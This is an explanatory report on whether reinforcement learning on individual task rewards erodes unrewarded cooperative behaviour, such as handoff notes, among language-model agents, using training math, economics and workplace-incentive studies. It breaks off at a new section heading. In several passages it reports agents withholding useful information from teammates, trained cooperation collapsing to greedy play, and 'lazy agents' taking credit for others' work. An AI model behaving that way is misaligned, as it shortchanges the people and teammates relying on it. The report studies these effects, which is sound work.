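# Do agents trained on task rewards lose unrewarded cooperative behaviour in multi-agent systems?

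## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next command. Such agents repair software, search documents and handle office work, and companies increasingly run several of them together. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) lists planners, solvers, reviewers, memory managers and orchestrators among the roles that designers now assign within a single system.

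Human teams depend on work that nobody assigns, such as writing down how a system behaves or explaining a half-finished job to whoever takes it over. Teams of agents depend on the same kind of work. But developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a score, and the score usually measures whether the agent finished its own task. The worry is that this training gradually reduces helpful behaviour that goes unrewarded.

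### A fix and a note

Suppose agent A fixes a bug in a program and stops, and agent B then takes over the program to add a feature. B cannot see A's working session, so it starts from the code and whatever A left beside it. While looking for the bug, A came across a second function that relies on the old, faulty behaviour and will break as soon as anyone extends it. A can warn B about this in a short note. Without the note, B will break the function unless it finds the problem itself.

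During training, automatic tests run on A's fix, and A's score depends only on whether the fix passes. The note doesn't affect the test results, so it doesn't affect A's score.

A handoff means passing work to another agent or person, along with what they need to continue it. Handoffs are a known weak point of agent teams. Liu describes agents that lose context when work changes hands and treat a compressed summary as the full record. A's note is also an example of unrewarded cooperative behaviour, an act that helps another agent or a person but that the actor's own training reward does not count. Tidying the code so that the tests run faster might also help B, but if the tests have a time limit, it can earn A a better score and so falls outside the definition.

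### What reinforcement learning changes

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The weights define a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the bug is fixed and the session is about to end, A's policy gives some probability to writing a note and some to stopping without one.

Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model makes several attempts from the same starting point and a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of the others, then changes the weights so that the actions in better-than-average attempts become more likely and the actions in worse ones less likely. After many rounds, the policy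 can differ a lot from that of the starting model (the model before this training).

The reward is a number in the training software, not something the agent receives and enjoys, as the word suggests. A need not see the number or be told that tests exist. After training, the number is usually no longer used, and the developer releases the policy that training produced.

With more than one agent, somebody has to decide whose results go into whose number. Piche and colleagues write $r^j$ for the reward of agent $j$, computed from that agent's own result. This is individual reward. The alternative is to give every agent the sum over the whole group,

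$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r^j,$$

which is a simple form of team reward. If A's score included the tests on B's new feature, a good note could raise A's score, and note-writing would no longer be unrewarded. An experiment with team reward can therefore show whether reward is able to produce help. It cannot show what becomes of help that reward leaves out.

The individual case is typical. Piche and colleagues observe that developers still train agentic systems from a single-agent perspective and treat any other agents as part of a fixed environment.

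### Citizenship behaviour, and how much of it an agent can show

Organisational psychologists have studied the human version of A's note for about four decades under the name organisational citizenship behaviour. Dennis Organ and colleagues coined the term in the early 1980s, and Organ gave the standard definition in 1988. The behaviour is discretionary, it is "not directly or explicitly recognized by the formal reward system", and it helps the organisation to function when added up over many people and occasions.

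Organ divided such behaviour into five dimensions. In 1990 Philip Podsakoff and three co-authors built a 24-item questionnaire on them, which became the usual instrument. The meanings below follow the wording reproduced in *The Influence of Leader-Follower Cognitive Style Similarity on Followers’ Organizational Citizenship Behaviors* (Armstrong and Qi, 2020). The sample items come from *An Evaluation of Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Argentero, Cortese and Ferretti, 2008), which adapted the questionnaire for Italian workers. The last column applies each dimension to agent A.

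| Dimension | Meaning for an employee | Sample item | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Helping a particular person with a work task or problem | "I help others who have heavy work load" | A answers B's question about the code, or sends B a file that B lacks |
| Courtesy | Acting early so that others do not run into work problems | "I am mindful of how my behaviour affects other people's jobs" | A leaves the note about the second function |
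| Conscientiousness | Going well beyond the minimum in attendance, rules and breaks | "I respect company rules and policies even when no one is watching me" | A follows the project's documentation rules where no test checks them; attendance and breaks have no counterpart |
| Civic virtue | Taking an active interest in the life of the organisation | "I read and keep up with organization announcements, memos, and so on" | A reports a fault that lies outside its own task; optional meetings and company functions have no counterpart |
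| Sportsmanship | Putting up with less than ideal circumstances without complaint | "I do not waste time complaining about trivial matters" | None |

This report excludes sportsmanship, which in people means tolerating annoyances without complaint, because nothing in the training or use of an agent clearly corresponds to it. If anything, complaining would be the cooperative behaviour, since an agent that reports every broken tool is probably helping its team.

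Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) made similar cuts in *Workerville* when they adapted a checklist of harmful workplace behaviour to AI agents. They redefined theft as the misuse of information, since agents can't take physical property, and removed withdrawal from work because attendance and working hours apply only to a human who is physically somewhere.

Which row an act falls into should not matter much. Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues (2009), in *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors*, report that managers often cannot tell altruism from courtesy and see both simply as helping. Among the 1,066 Italian participants of Argentero and colleagues, only altruism, conscientiousness and civic virtue could be distinguished as separate factors. A cruder division by beneficiary is more useful here. Some acts help a particular colleague and others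 help the organisation at large. For agents, these become helping B and looking after the shared codebase and its documentation, and an agent could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

The analogy covers only acts. In Liu's account, motivation, identity and trust sustain people's conduct in organisations, while prompts, memory, tools and permissions sustain agents' conduct. A note left by agent A counts as help if agent B can use it, without any assumption that A is being kind.

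In 1997 Organ dropped the clause about reward from his definition and redefined citizenship behaviour as "performance that supports the social and psychological environment in which task performance takes place". Neves, Palma-Moreira and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational citizenship behavior*, trace the change to criticisms of two claims in the earlier definition, that the behaviour is discretionary and that superiors do not reward it. Managers often do reward it, with better appraisals and in their decisions about pay and promotion.

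For trained agents, the clause that Organ dropped is the useful one, because a developer can read the reward function's code and see whether a note affects the score, while a manager's unspoken approval is hard to observe. This is harder to determine when the score comes from a person or a second model that reads everything A wrote. Such a grader, like a manager, may score a fix higher because a helpful note came with it. Developers also tend to train a model in several stages, and an earlier stage may have rewarded the same helpfulness that a later stage ignores. "Unrewarded" always refers to the reward in the training under study.

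The cooperative act does not have to be optional. If A's instructions ask for a note but the tests don't check for it, the note is no longer A's free choice, but writing it still earns no reward. The question includes this case, which may well be the most common one in practice.

### Lost, never there, kept or gained

Let $h_0$ be the share of runs in which the starting model leaves B a usable note, and $h_1$ the share after training on the task reward. If $h_1$ is clearly lower than $h_0$, training caused the model to lose cooperative behaviour. If both are near zero, the model had almost none to lose, and training didn't add any. If $h_0$ is well above zero and $h_1$ is about the same, the model kept its cooperative behaviour. If $h_1$ is clearly higher, the model gained some. This can happen even though the reward doesn't count the note, for instance because the model learns to work carefully,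 which raises test scores, and then writes its notes carefully too.

If training removed the behaviour, a developer might change the reward or stop training earlier. If the behaviour was never there, the developer has to teach it, because protecting the starting model's habits would not help. Looking only at the trained agent can't distinguish these cases, since it leaves no note in either.

That is why evidence of loss has to come from one model at two points in its training. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), agents that learned from task success alone gradually got worse during training at proactivity (asking the user when something essential is missing, and only then) and at personalisation. This counts as a loss because the decline happened within the training runs. Agents without a reward for proactivity also tended to ask users many poor questions instead of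 the ones that would have removed a real obstacle. The number of questions could therefore have risen while their usefulness fell. For the same reason, $h_0$ and $h_1$ have to count only notes that B can use, which excludes boilerplate.

Piche and colleagues also followed models through training. Several open models initially tended to cooperate, and training on individual reward drove their average payoffs down to the level of greedy play in all three two-player games. This is also a loss of cooperation, but the games were social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating although both do better if both cooperate. Cooperating therefore reduced a model's individual reward, whereas leaving the note does not affect A's reward. A result about one case may not hold for the other.

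Comparing different finished models cannot show that any of them lost cooperative behaviour. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model into a game in which agents need information from one another and lose nothing by sending it. Groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. This gap does not show that whatever made o3 stronger also made it less helpful, because the two are separate products rather than one model before and after further training on a known reward. The experiment included no earlier version of either, so we cannot tell from it whether the model that became o3 shared information freely before its reinforcement training.

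Even a proper before-and-after comparison can't show whether the task reward caused the drop or whether any long spell of further training would have done the same. To distinguish these, experimenters can train a second copy of the starting model using the same procedure but a different reward. Piche and colleagues describe a suitable pair of methods, individual-reward and sum-of-rewards, which use the same algorithm and differ only in the number that each agent's training maximises. If notes disappear when A's reward covers only its own tests but survive when it also covers B's, the reward is the likely cause.

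### A payoff in a prompt is not a training reward

Many experiments on cooperation among language models involve no training whatever. The experimenters write a prompt, the text that sets up the task, and describe in it what each agent stands to earn. Yadav and colleagues work this way. Agent $i$ earns a fixed revenue $r$ for each task it submits, so over $T$ rounds its own payoff is

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r \cdot x_{i,t},$$

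where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent submits a task in round $t$ and 0 if it does not. Sending information to another agent appears nowhere in this formula. It is zero-cost help, which neither raises nor lowers the helper's own payoff. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the total, $W = \sum_j R_j$, and truthful sending raises $W$.

The reward structure here is the same as in A, with a reward for an agent's own task and none for helping, but $R_i$ is never used to update the weights. The models finish the game with the policies they had at the start, and their behaviour reflects earlier training that isn't recorded in the game. They are responding to a description, and a different description may change their behaviour at once. When Yadav and colleagues offered a small bonus for each truthful message, some models that had withheld information began to share it. This shows how already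 trained models react to an incentive on offer, but not how a model would behave if its training had rewarded truthful messages many times or not at all.

A training reward, by contrast, changes the model's weights whether or not any text mentions the reward, and its effects can persist in situations where nobody is scoring the model. Agent A might stop leaving notes without ever having read that notes earn no reward.

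Prompted games are still useful for measurement. A researcher could run the ten-agent game on a starting model, train that model on test results alone, and run the game again. The payoffs in the prompt would be the same both times, so a clear fall in sharing would point to something that happened between the runs.

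## What reward does in theory to behaviour it does not count

Suppose a developer keeps training agent A only on the results of A's own tests, which ignore whether A leaves notes for agent B. On average, the training update makes A neither more nor less likely to leave notes, provided that doing so doesn't affect A's score and has nothing in common with behaviour that does. Most of the theoretical case for expecting A to lose the habit therefore rests on small side effects, such as the extra length of a note.

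### The update, and a note that costs nothing

Methods of the kind that Piche and colleagues use are called policy-gradient methods. They shift the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $J$ for the average reward, $s_t$ for everything the agent has in front of it at step $t$, and $a_t$ for what it writes next. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the attempt did than average, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many attempts. The further an attempt scores above or below average, the more strongly training raises or lowers the probability of its actions. With several agents, Piche and colleagues apply the same formula to each agent separately,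 using that agent's own advantage.

Now take the moment when A has finished the fix and either writes the note or stops. Let $p$ be the probability of writing it, and let a single adjustable number control $p$ (its log-odds). The average push on that number is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{note}}-\bar R_{\text{no note}}\big),$$

where the two $\bar R$ are A's average rewards with and without the note. The tests give the same result either way, so the bracket is zero. This is true even if A tends to write notes after its better fixes, because the comparison is between writing and not writing after the same fix.

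A push that averages zero is still rarely zero in any one batch. If A makes eight attempts and the only two failures happen to be the two without notes, the update makes notes more likely. The next batch may make them less likely. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive that for simple learning agents these fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, so four times as much data halves them. Over a long run, the chance pushes can still add up. One trained copy of A might end up writing more notes than the starting model and another fewer, with no trend across copies. If an experimenter trains only one copy and it writes fewer notes, the drop may be due to chance.

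### Notes that cost something, pay something or resemble something else

Notes take tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), and tokens often affect the score. The conventional way to discourage long answers, according to *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is to give 1 for a correct answer and subtract an amount proportional to its length. A length limit can also discourage them, without an explicit penalty. Chang and colleagues gave a small reasoning model maths problems to solve within 8,192 tokens. Of the responses that hit the limit before the model finished reasoning, 23.2% already contained the right answer. The model failed these problems because it kept writing, and on average 60.9% of the reasoning in these responses came after the right answer. An agent that writes its note before submitting the fix likewise risks hitting the limit before it submits.

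The note can also raise A's own score. If A returns to the second function later in the same attempt, its note may save it a mistake, and training then strengthens note-writing like any other useful step. A benefit to B can come back to A as well, if B responds to how A has behaved. Geng and colleagues analyse a game in which helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the other player $b$, with $b$ larger than $c$. When the players meet once, refusing to help is the only equilibrium. When they meet repeatedly, a strategy that helps after both players made the same choice and refuses after they made different ones is stable if

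$$\gamma>\frac{c}{b-c},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight that a learner gives to the next round's reward relative to this round's. If a note costs A 0.05 and gains B 0.2, $\gamma$ has to exceed one third. That is not a demanding condition, but in the ordinary case A's attempt ends when its tests have run, and nothing that B does afterwards enters A's reward.

The hardest effects to foresee come from shared weights. A model has no separate dial for notes. When training adjusts the weights because of some other action $x$, the log-probability of the note changes by approximately

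$$\eta\,A_x\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{note}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product is large and positive if the changes that make $x$ more likely also make the note more likely. Punishing $x$ then reduces notes, and rewarding $x$ increases them.

Suppose A has a habit of checking a finished fix over and over, and the developer adds a length penalty to stop it. A writes both the checks and the handoff note after finishing the fix, so it may learn to stop early in general. Chang and colleagues make a similar objection to ordinary length penalties, which discourage all tokens alike when only some are redundant. Their own method penalises only the reasoning that follows the first complete answer. Such redundant reasoning made up 14.2% of the resulting model's reasoning, compared with 20% to 28% in five models that other groups had trained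 to reason briefly. Even this more precise penalty applies to the part of the work where a handoff note would come. However, the experiments covered only mathematical reasoning, and no one in them needed a note.

Shared weights can also favour a habit that is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner with one adjustable number for each complete outcome. In A's case "fix passes, with note" would be one outcome and "fix passes, without note" another. They show that

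$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage. Suppose A passes half the time and writes a note 80% of the time. The two passing outcomes have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and both have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so among passing attempts the version with the note gains ground although it earns nothing extra. If A had started with notes in 20% of attempts, they would have lost ground at the same rate. The effect disappears once every attempt passes, because no outcome is then better than average.

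In this learner, the fix and the note become more or less likely together. A language model lies somewhere between this learner and one that decides about the note separately. The claim of "no systematic push" is exactly true only for a learner that decides separately.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often include a term in the training objective that keeps the model close to where it started. The objective becomes

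$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over what the trained model writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against reward.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, $R(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every possible output $y$. Otherwise moving a little probability from an output with a low value to one with a high value would improve the objective. Solving for $\pi$ gives

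$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Physicists call this expression the Boltzmann distribution. Under it, agent A's final odds of writing a note equal its starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference the note makes to A's reward.

Suppose A initially writes the note 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If writing the note lowers A's reward by 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$. They fall to about 2.4 to 1, so A writes the note 71% of the time. In the last row of the table below, a team reward is 0.2 higher when A writes the note, and the 0.05 reduction still applies to A.

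| Effect of the note on A's reward | $\beta$ | Share of attempts with a note at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 80% |
| −0.05 | 0.1 | 71% |
| −0.05 | 0.01 | 3% |
| +0.2 − 0.05 | 0.1 | 95% |

The second and third rows differ only in $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty for drift. The same loss of reward hardly affects how often A writes the note when the penalty is strong, but almost eliminates the note when the penalty is weak. A writes the note exactly half the time when doing so lowers its reward by $\beta\ln4$, which is about 0.14 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.014 for $\beta=0.01$.

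In practice $\beta$ is often smaller still. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if the starting model writes two outputs equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, that one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other at the optimum. If including a note reduced the reward by only 0.005, half a per cent of the reward for a passing fix, the probability of a note would fall from 80% to 3%.

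GX-Chen and colleagues also prove the result in the table's first row, that two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio whatever the value of $\beta$. This protects a note that does not affect the reward, but it also means training on the task will not create a habit the starting model lacks. Suppose A initially writes the note in 0.1% of attempts. With $\beta=0.1$, the team reward in the last row would raise that to only about 0.45%. With $\beta=0.01$, the optimum is above 99.9%, but if attempts are sampled in groups of eight, only about one group in 125 would contain a note at first, and training has nothing to reinforce until one appears.

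All these figures describe the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of it. At the start, the push on the note is $p(1-p)$ times the reward A loses by writing it, or 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008. A coding step that A takes half the time and that turns failure into success gets a push of 0.25, about thirty times as much. A short run could therefore make A better at fixing bugs while barely changing how often it writes notes.

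Behaviour could also change more than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it cannot, a small $\beta$ favours policies that concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs, even if they lose much of the starting model's variety. A note that has no effect on reward could then become universal or vanish, depending on which outputs remain. Some developers also leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The published objective of *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* limits the size of each update but has no such penalty. Without it, if writing the note lowers A's reward at all, the optimal policy is never to write it, and only the length of training determines how close A gets to that policy.

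### When every attempt succeeds

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), changes the speed of this process. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm computes each attempt's advantage as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. The other members of the group are further attempts by the same model at the same task, so this comparison doesn't set A against B.

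Suppose A makes eight attempts at a bug it finds easy, and all eight fixes pass. Six attempts include a note and two do not. If writing a note does not affect the reward, every attempt scores 1, every advantage is zero, and A learns nothing from the group. If a note lowers the reward by 0.05, six attempts score 0.95 and two score 1. The standard deviation is about 0.022, and the advantages are −0.58 for each attempt with a note and +1.73 for each attempt without. A would get the same advantages from a hard bug on which two fixes passed and six failed, so training discourages the note as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer.

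Reducing the loss of reward from writing the note doesn't help. If the loss is 0.0005, the differences in reward and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold, so the advantages stay the same. Chang and colleagues derive this for their length penalty, whose coefficient cancels when every answer in a group is correct, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of only two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference in reward.

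A single failure in the group can shrink the gap in advantage between passing attempts with and without a note from 2.3 to 0.15. If one of the six attempts with a note fails and the other seven attempts pass, the standard deviation rises to about 0.34, and a passing attempt has an advantage of +0.33 with a note and +0.48 without one. The problem therefore grows as A improves and more of its groups consist entirely of successes. If the penalty is large enough, passing attempts with a note may receive negative advantages even in a group that includes a failure. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns that with 15 of 16 answers correct, correct answers of above-average length can receive negative advantages.

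These problems arise with fractional rewards, not with plain pass/fail scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that with pass/fail scores the size of the update is exactly the group's standard deviation, which is zero when all attempts get the same score. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training models to make recommendations, gives the example of a fractional reward based on the votes of 40 people. An attempt that gets one vote can receive the same advantage as one that gets all 40, if that vote is the only difference within its group. The same paper's experiments suggest that this is a worst case. One model's training broke down under such rewards, while another, trained with a control on length, did about as well as with pass/fail scores.

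The evidence from Chang and colleagues is also mixed. Their coefficient should have mattered little under GRPO if all-correct groups had dominated training, but the smaller of two values gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length. They also tried DAPO, a variant that discards all-correct groups. DAPO should have shortened answers more slowly if those groups were the main cause of shortening, but it made them as short in 50 steps as GRPO did in 600. DAPO also has its own penalty for overlong answers, which could account for some of the difference, but the result does not support the all-correct-group explanation.

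A developer can avoid the amplification by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the all-passing group the advantages would then be −0.0125 and +0.0375, in proportion to the reward lost by writing the note. Omitting the division seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of the update, including one without the division, in short runs on school mathematics. Their final accuracies were all between 0.497 and 0.537.

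### Credit for one note in a large team

If the developer wants notes, the obvious step is to reward A for B's success as well. The worked example assumed that this adds 0.2 to A's reward and that training detects it. Working out which action by which agent earned a shared or delayed reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the team grows.

Suppose that each agent in a team passes its own tests about half the time, independently of the others, and that A's note raises B's chance of passing by 0.2. Every agent receives the sum of all the results as its reward. The note adds 0.2 to that sum on average, whatever the team's size, but the sum's standard deviation is about $0.5\sqrt{n}$ for a team of $n$. The table assumes that A writes the note in 80% of attempts. It shows roughly how many attempts are needed before the difference in average reward between attempts with and without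 the note is twice its standard error.

| Team size | Standard deviation of the team reward | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 310 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 5 | 16,000 |

If A were scored only on B's result, about 160 attempts would be enough. The remaining attempts are needed to average out the successes and failures of agents that the note never affected. A's other actions also get credit and blame for those results, and an agent that contributes nothing can be rewarded for its teammates' work (the "lazy agent" problem).

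The difficulty also arises within a single attempt. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* uses an objective that gives the same advantage to every token the agent writes in an attempt. If the agent writes a useful note after a bad fix, training therefore discourages both, and the difference between them emerges only over many attempts.

Researchers can remove some of the noise. Piche and colleagues compare games that share a random seed, so that differences in reward come from the agents' actions and not from chance differences in how the games start. Replaying the rest of the work many times from the moment of A's decision, with and without the note, would be more exact. They rule out that kind of sampling for games with several agents and rounds because the number of playthroughs needed grows exponentially.

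Training can also reduce note-writing when the team reward is divided by the number of agents. In a team of ten, the note's contribution of 0.2 becomes 0.02 for each member. If the full 0.05 for writing it still comes out of A's reward, the note lowers that reward by 0.03 overall. With $\beta=0.1$, A then writes the note 75% of the time at the optimum, less often than at the start, even though the reward covers the whole team and the note contributes four times the 0.05 deducted for writing it.

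### What economists predicted about unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in economics. It models an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, and the employee chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise pay minus the personal cost of working. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by pupils' test scores, which may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

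A small case shows the mechanism. Let $t_1$ be effort on fixing bugs, which earns a bonus of $a$ per unit, and $t_2$ effort on helping colleagues, which earns nothing. Let the employee's personal cost be

$$\tfrac12t_1^2+\tfrac12t_2^2+k\,t_1t_2-t_1-t_2.$$

The last two terms mean that the employee enjoys a certain amount of both kinds of work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume. If $k$ is positive, doing more of one task makes the other more tiring, and if it is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier. Setting the marginal cost of fixing to $a$ and that of helping to zero gives the following efforts.

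| Interaction between the tasks | Fixing and helping without a bonus | Fixing and helping with $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| They compete ($k=0.5$) | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2.00 and 0 |
| They are independent ($k=0$) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| They support each other ($k=-0.5$) | 2.00 and 2.00 | 3.33 and 2.67 |

The bonus eliminates help in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and increases it in the third. The multitask model predicts that rewarding measured work drives out unmeasured work only where the two compete, though people sometimes cite it as if it showed that rewards always have this effect.

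Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for complete competition, where only total effort matters to the employee. Their example is a building contractor whose unmeasurable qualities include courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. If the job is worthless without any of these, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure other parts of the work. By the same reasoning, they warn that bonuses for individual projects would be dangerous when people divide their time between those projects and a team effort in which nobody can tell who contributed what. To avoid the problem, they suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another.

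*Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) models two agents who each choose how much effort to put into their own task and how much into helping the other, while their employer chooses how pay depends on the results. In a simpler version, in Itoh's *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991), an agent's pay is a fixed sum plus a share of its own result and a share of its colleague's. Without a share in the colleague's result, an agent gives no help beyond what it enjoys giving, and if its pay falls when the colleague does well, it has a reason to harm the colleague's work. A large share encourages help, but it exposes the agent to a risk that the agent mostly can't control and may lead the agent to put less effort into its own task.

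Itoh finds that the employer should want either a clean division of labour, with no help between workers, or a substantial amount of help. *Relational contracting and endogenous formation of teamwork* (Ishihara, 2017) reaches the same conclusion for agreements that rest on an ongoing relationship. Part of the reason is that a small incentive to help may produce no help at all. If A loses 0.05 by writing a note and B gains 0.2, a self-interested A writes notes only if it receives more than a quarter of B's gain, so a smaller share exposes A to risk without producing any notes.

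### Where a trained model differs from an employee

Competition between tasks carries over to agents, but for a different reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee has limited attention and finds extra work tiring. Agent A has no dislike of work that could affect the update, so its note competes with its fix only if training makes them compete, for example through a length penalty or a token limit. Without such a constraint, the second row of the table applies and the note should survive, apart from the effects of noise and shared weights. Two developers who use the same tests but different length limits could therefore get opposite results.

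Itoh allows in a footnote that agents may enjoy helping without reward up to some limit. The rough counterpart for A is its starting habit, and $\beta$ determines how much reward it takes to override that habit. But the developer chooses $\beta$ and can set it to zero, whereas an employer has no such control over how much an employee enjoys helping.

The assumption that fails most clearly is that the agent knows the pay scheme and picks the best response to it. Such an agent would never leave notes if it received one fifth of B's gain and would always leave them if it received one third. Training instead moves A gradually from its starting point, and with $\beta=0.1$ the optimum at a share of one fifth is still to leave notes 78% of the time. The employee in these models also has no history, so effort returns to its old level when the bonus ends, whereas A's weights stay as they are when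 training ends.

Risk aversion doesn't apply to A either, because A doesn't need extra reward to accept an uncertain one. This removes one of Itoh's main objections to team pay, though an uncertain reward still slows training, as in the team of a hundred.

A developer also cannot adopt the fixed wage. An employee on a fixed wage still does as much work as he or she enjoys, and will follow instructions about how to divide it. But a constant reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so A would learn nothing about fixing bugs. Separating the jobs is easier to copy. A developer could train one agent on test results and assign the documentation to another, whose reward depends on whether B can use it. The documentation would still leave out what only A noticed while looking for the bug, unless the second agent can read A's working session.

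## Studies of helping at work under individual performance pay

In the multitask model, a bonus for measured work reduces helping only if the two compete, for instance for an employee's time. Results from experiments and surveys with people are broadly consistent with this. Under individual performance pay, people help less when helping takes time they could spend earning money, or when it strengthens a rival for promotion. When helping takes little time and colleagues are not rivals, individual performance pay seems to make much less difference.

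### Help during a timed task

Wright, George and colleagues (1993), in *Productivity and Extra-Role Behavior*, had 154 people process orders for 20 minutes. Each participant had an easy, moderate or difficult goal and received either a flat rate or a bonus for reaching it. During the task, a confederate of the experimenters posed as a co-worker and asked for help. Participants with harder goals performed better, and those with both a difficult goal and a bonus helped least.

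A difficult goal leaves little spare time. Participants who stopped to answer questions could lose their whole bonus, because it depended on reaching the goal, while those on flat pay lost no money by stopping. Agent A is in a similar position when it has to fix a hard bug under a tight token limit.

Participants also rated how committed they were to their goals. Wright reports in *Goal Setting and Monetary Incentives*, a later article about the dangers of both techniques, that helping stayed fairly common among people with little commitment and among committed people on flat pay. It was much less common among committed people who were offered a bonus. The experimenters set the goals and the pay but not the commitment, so differences between people may explain part of this pattern. Bonuses also tend to make people more committed to a goal, which may be one way they reduce helping.

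Help does not necessarily keep falling as goals get harder. Wright cites two studies in which people with goal-based bonuses performed worst when their goals were hardest, apparently because many rejected the goal and set themselves a lower one. Someone who has given up on the bonus no longer risks losing it by taking time to answer a colleague's questions.

Wright describes two other experiments that involved no co-worker but resemble A's situation when it notices the second function. Participants revised a promotional brochure that contained grammatical mistakes and some very inappropriate content. Those whose goal was to correct a set number of errors were less likely to remove or rewrite the inappropriate content than those told to do their best.

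### Own work against a teammate's

For *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2011) put 304 students into 76 teams of four. Each team defended a simulated airspace for 30 minutes, with each player responsible for one area. One player in each team had half of the team's workload and needed help from the other three. The researchers measured help by counting the enemy targets that a player destroyed in a teammate's area.

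In about half the teams, every member earned $10 if the team beat another team. In the rest, $5 depended on the team's result and $5 on beating the player in the same seat on the other team. Teammates therefore never competed with one another for money.

Under the mixed scheme, players carried out 2.76 more actions in their own areas (the overall average was about 60) and destroyed 1.28 fewer targets for teammates (the average was 4.9). Own work therefore rose by about 5%, while help fell by about a quarter. Players also worked faster and made more mistakes, and their teams did worse overall. The raw correlation between mixed pay and help was weak (−0.09), but the effect became clear once Barnes and colleagues adjusted for workload and cognitive ability.

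Helping was rewarded under both schemes because it raised the team's score. The instructions also imply that a player earned five individual points for destroying an enemy, whether in their own area or a teammate's. But a player lost individual points for every second an enemy stayed in their own area. The students seem to have shifted their effort because defending their own area was rewarded somewhat better than helping, even though helping was rewarded too.

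The experiment had no purely individual pay scheme, but Barnes and colleagues cite one that did. In that experiment, by Quigley and others (2007), 60 pairs of students took part in a decision-making simulation. Pairs shared less information under individual pay than under group pay, and mixed pay was no better than individual pay.

These laboratory results are the best evidence that individual incentives cause people to move time and attention towards paid work, because the experimenters assigned the pay schemes. The shift took half an hour or less, so it is weak evidence about whether participants had become less willing to help in general. They may have been responding only to the current incentive, as a language model does when a prompt describes its payoff, and might have gladly answered the co-worker's questions once the 20 minutes were over.

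### Promotion contests and piece rates

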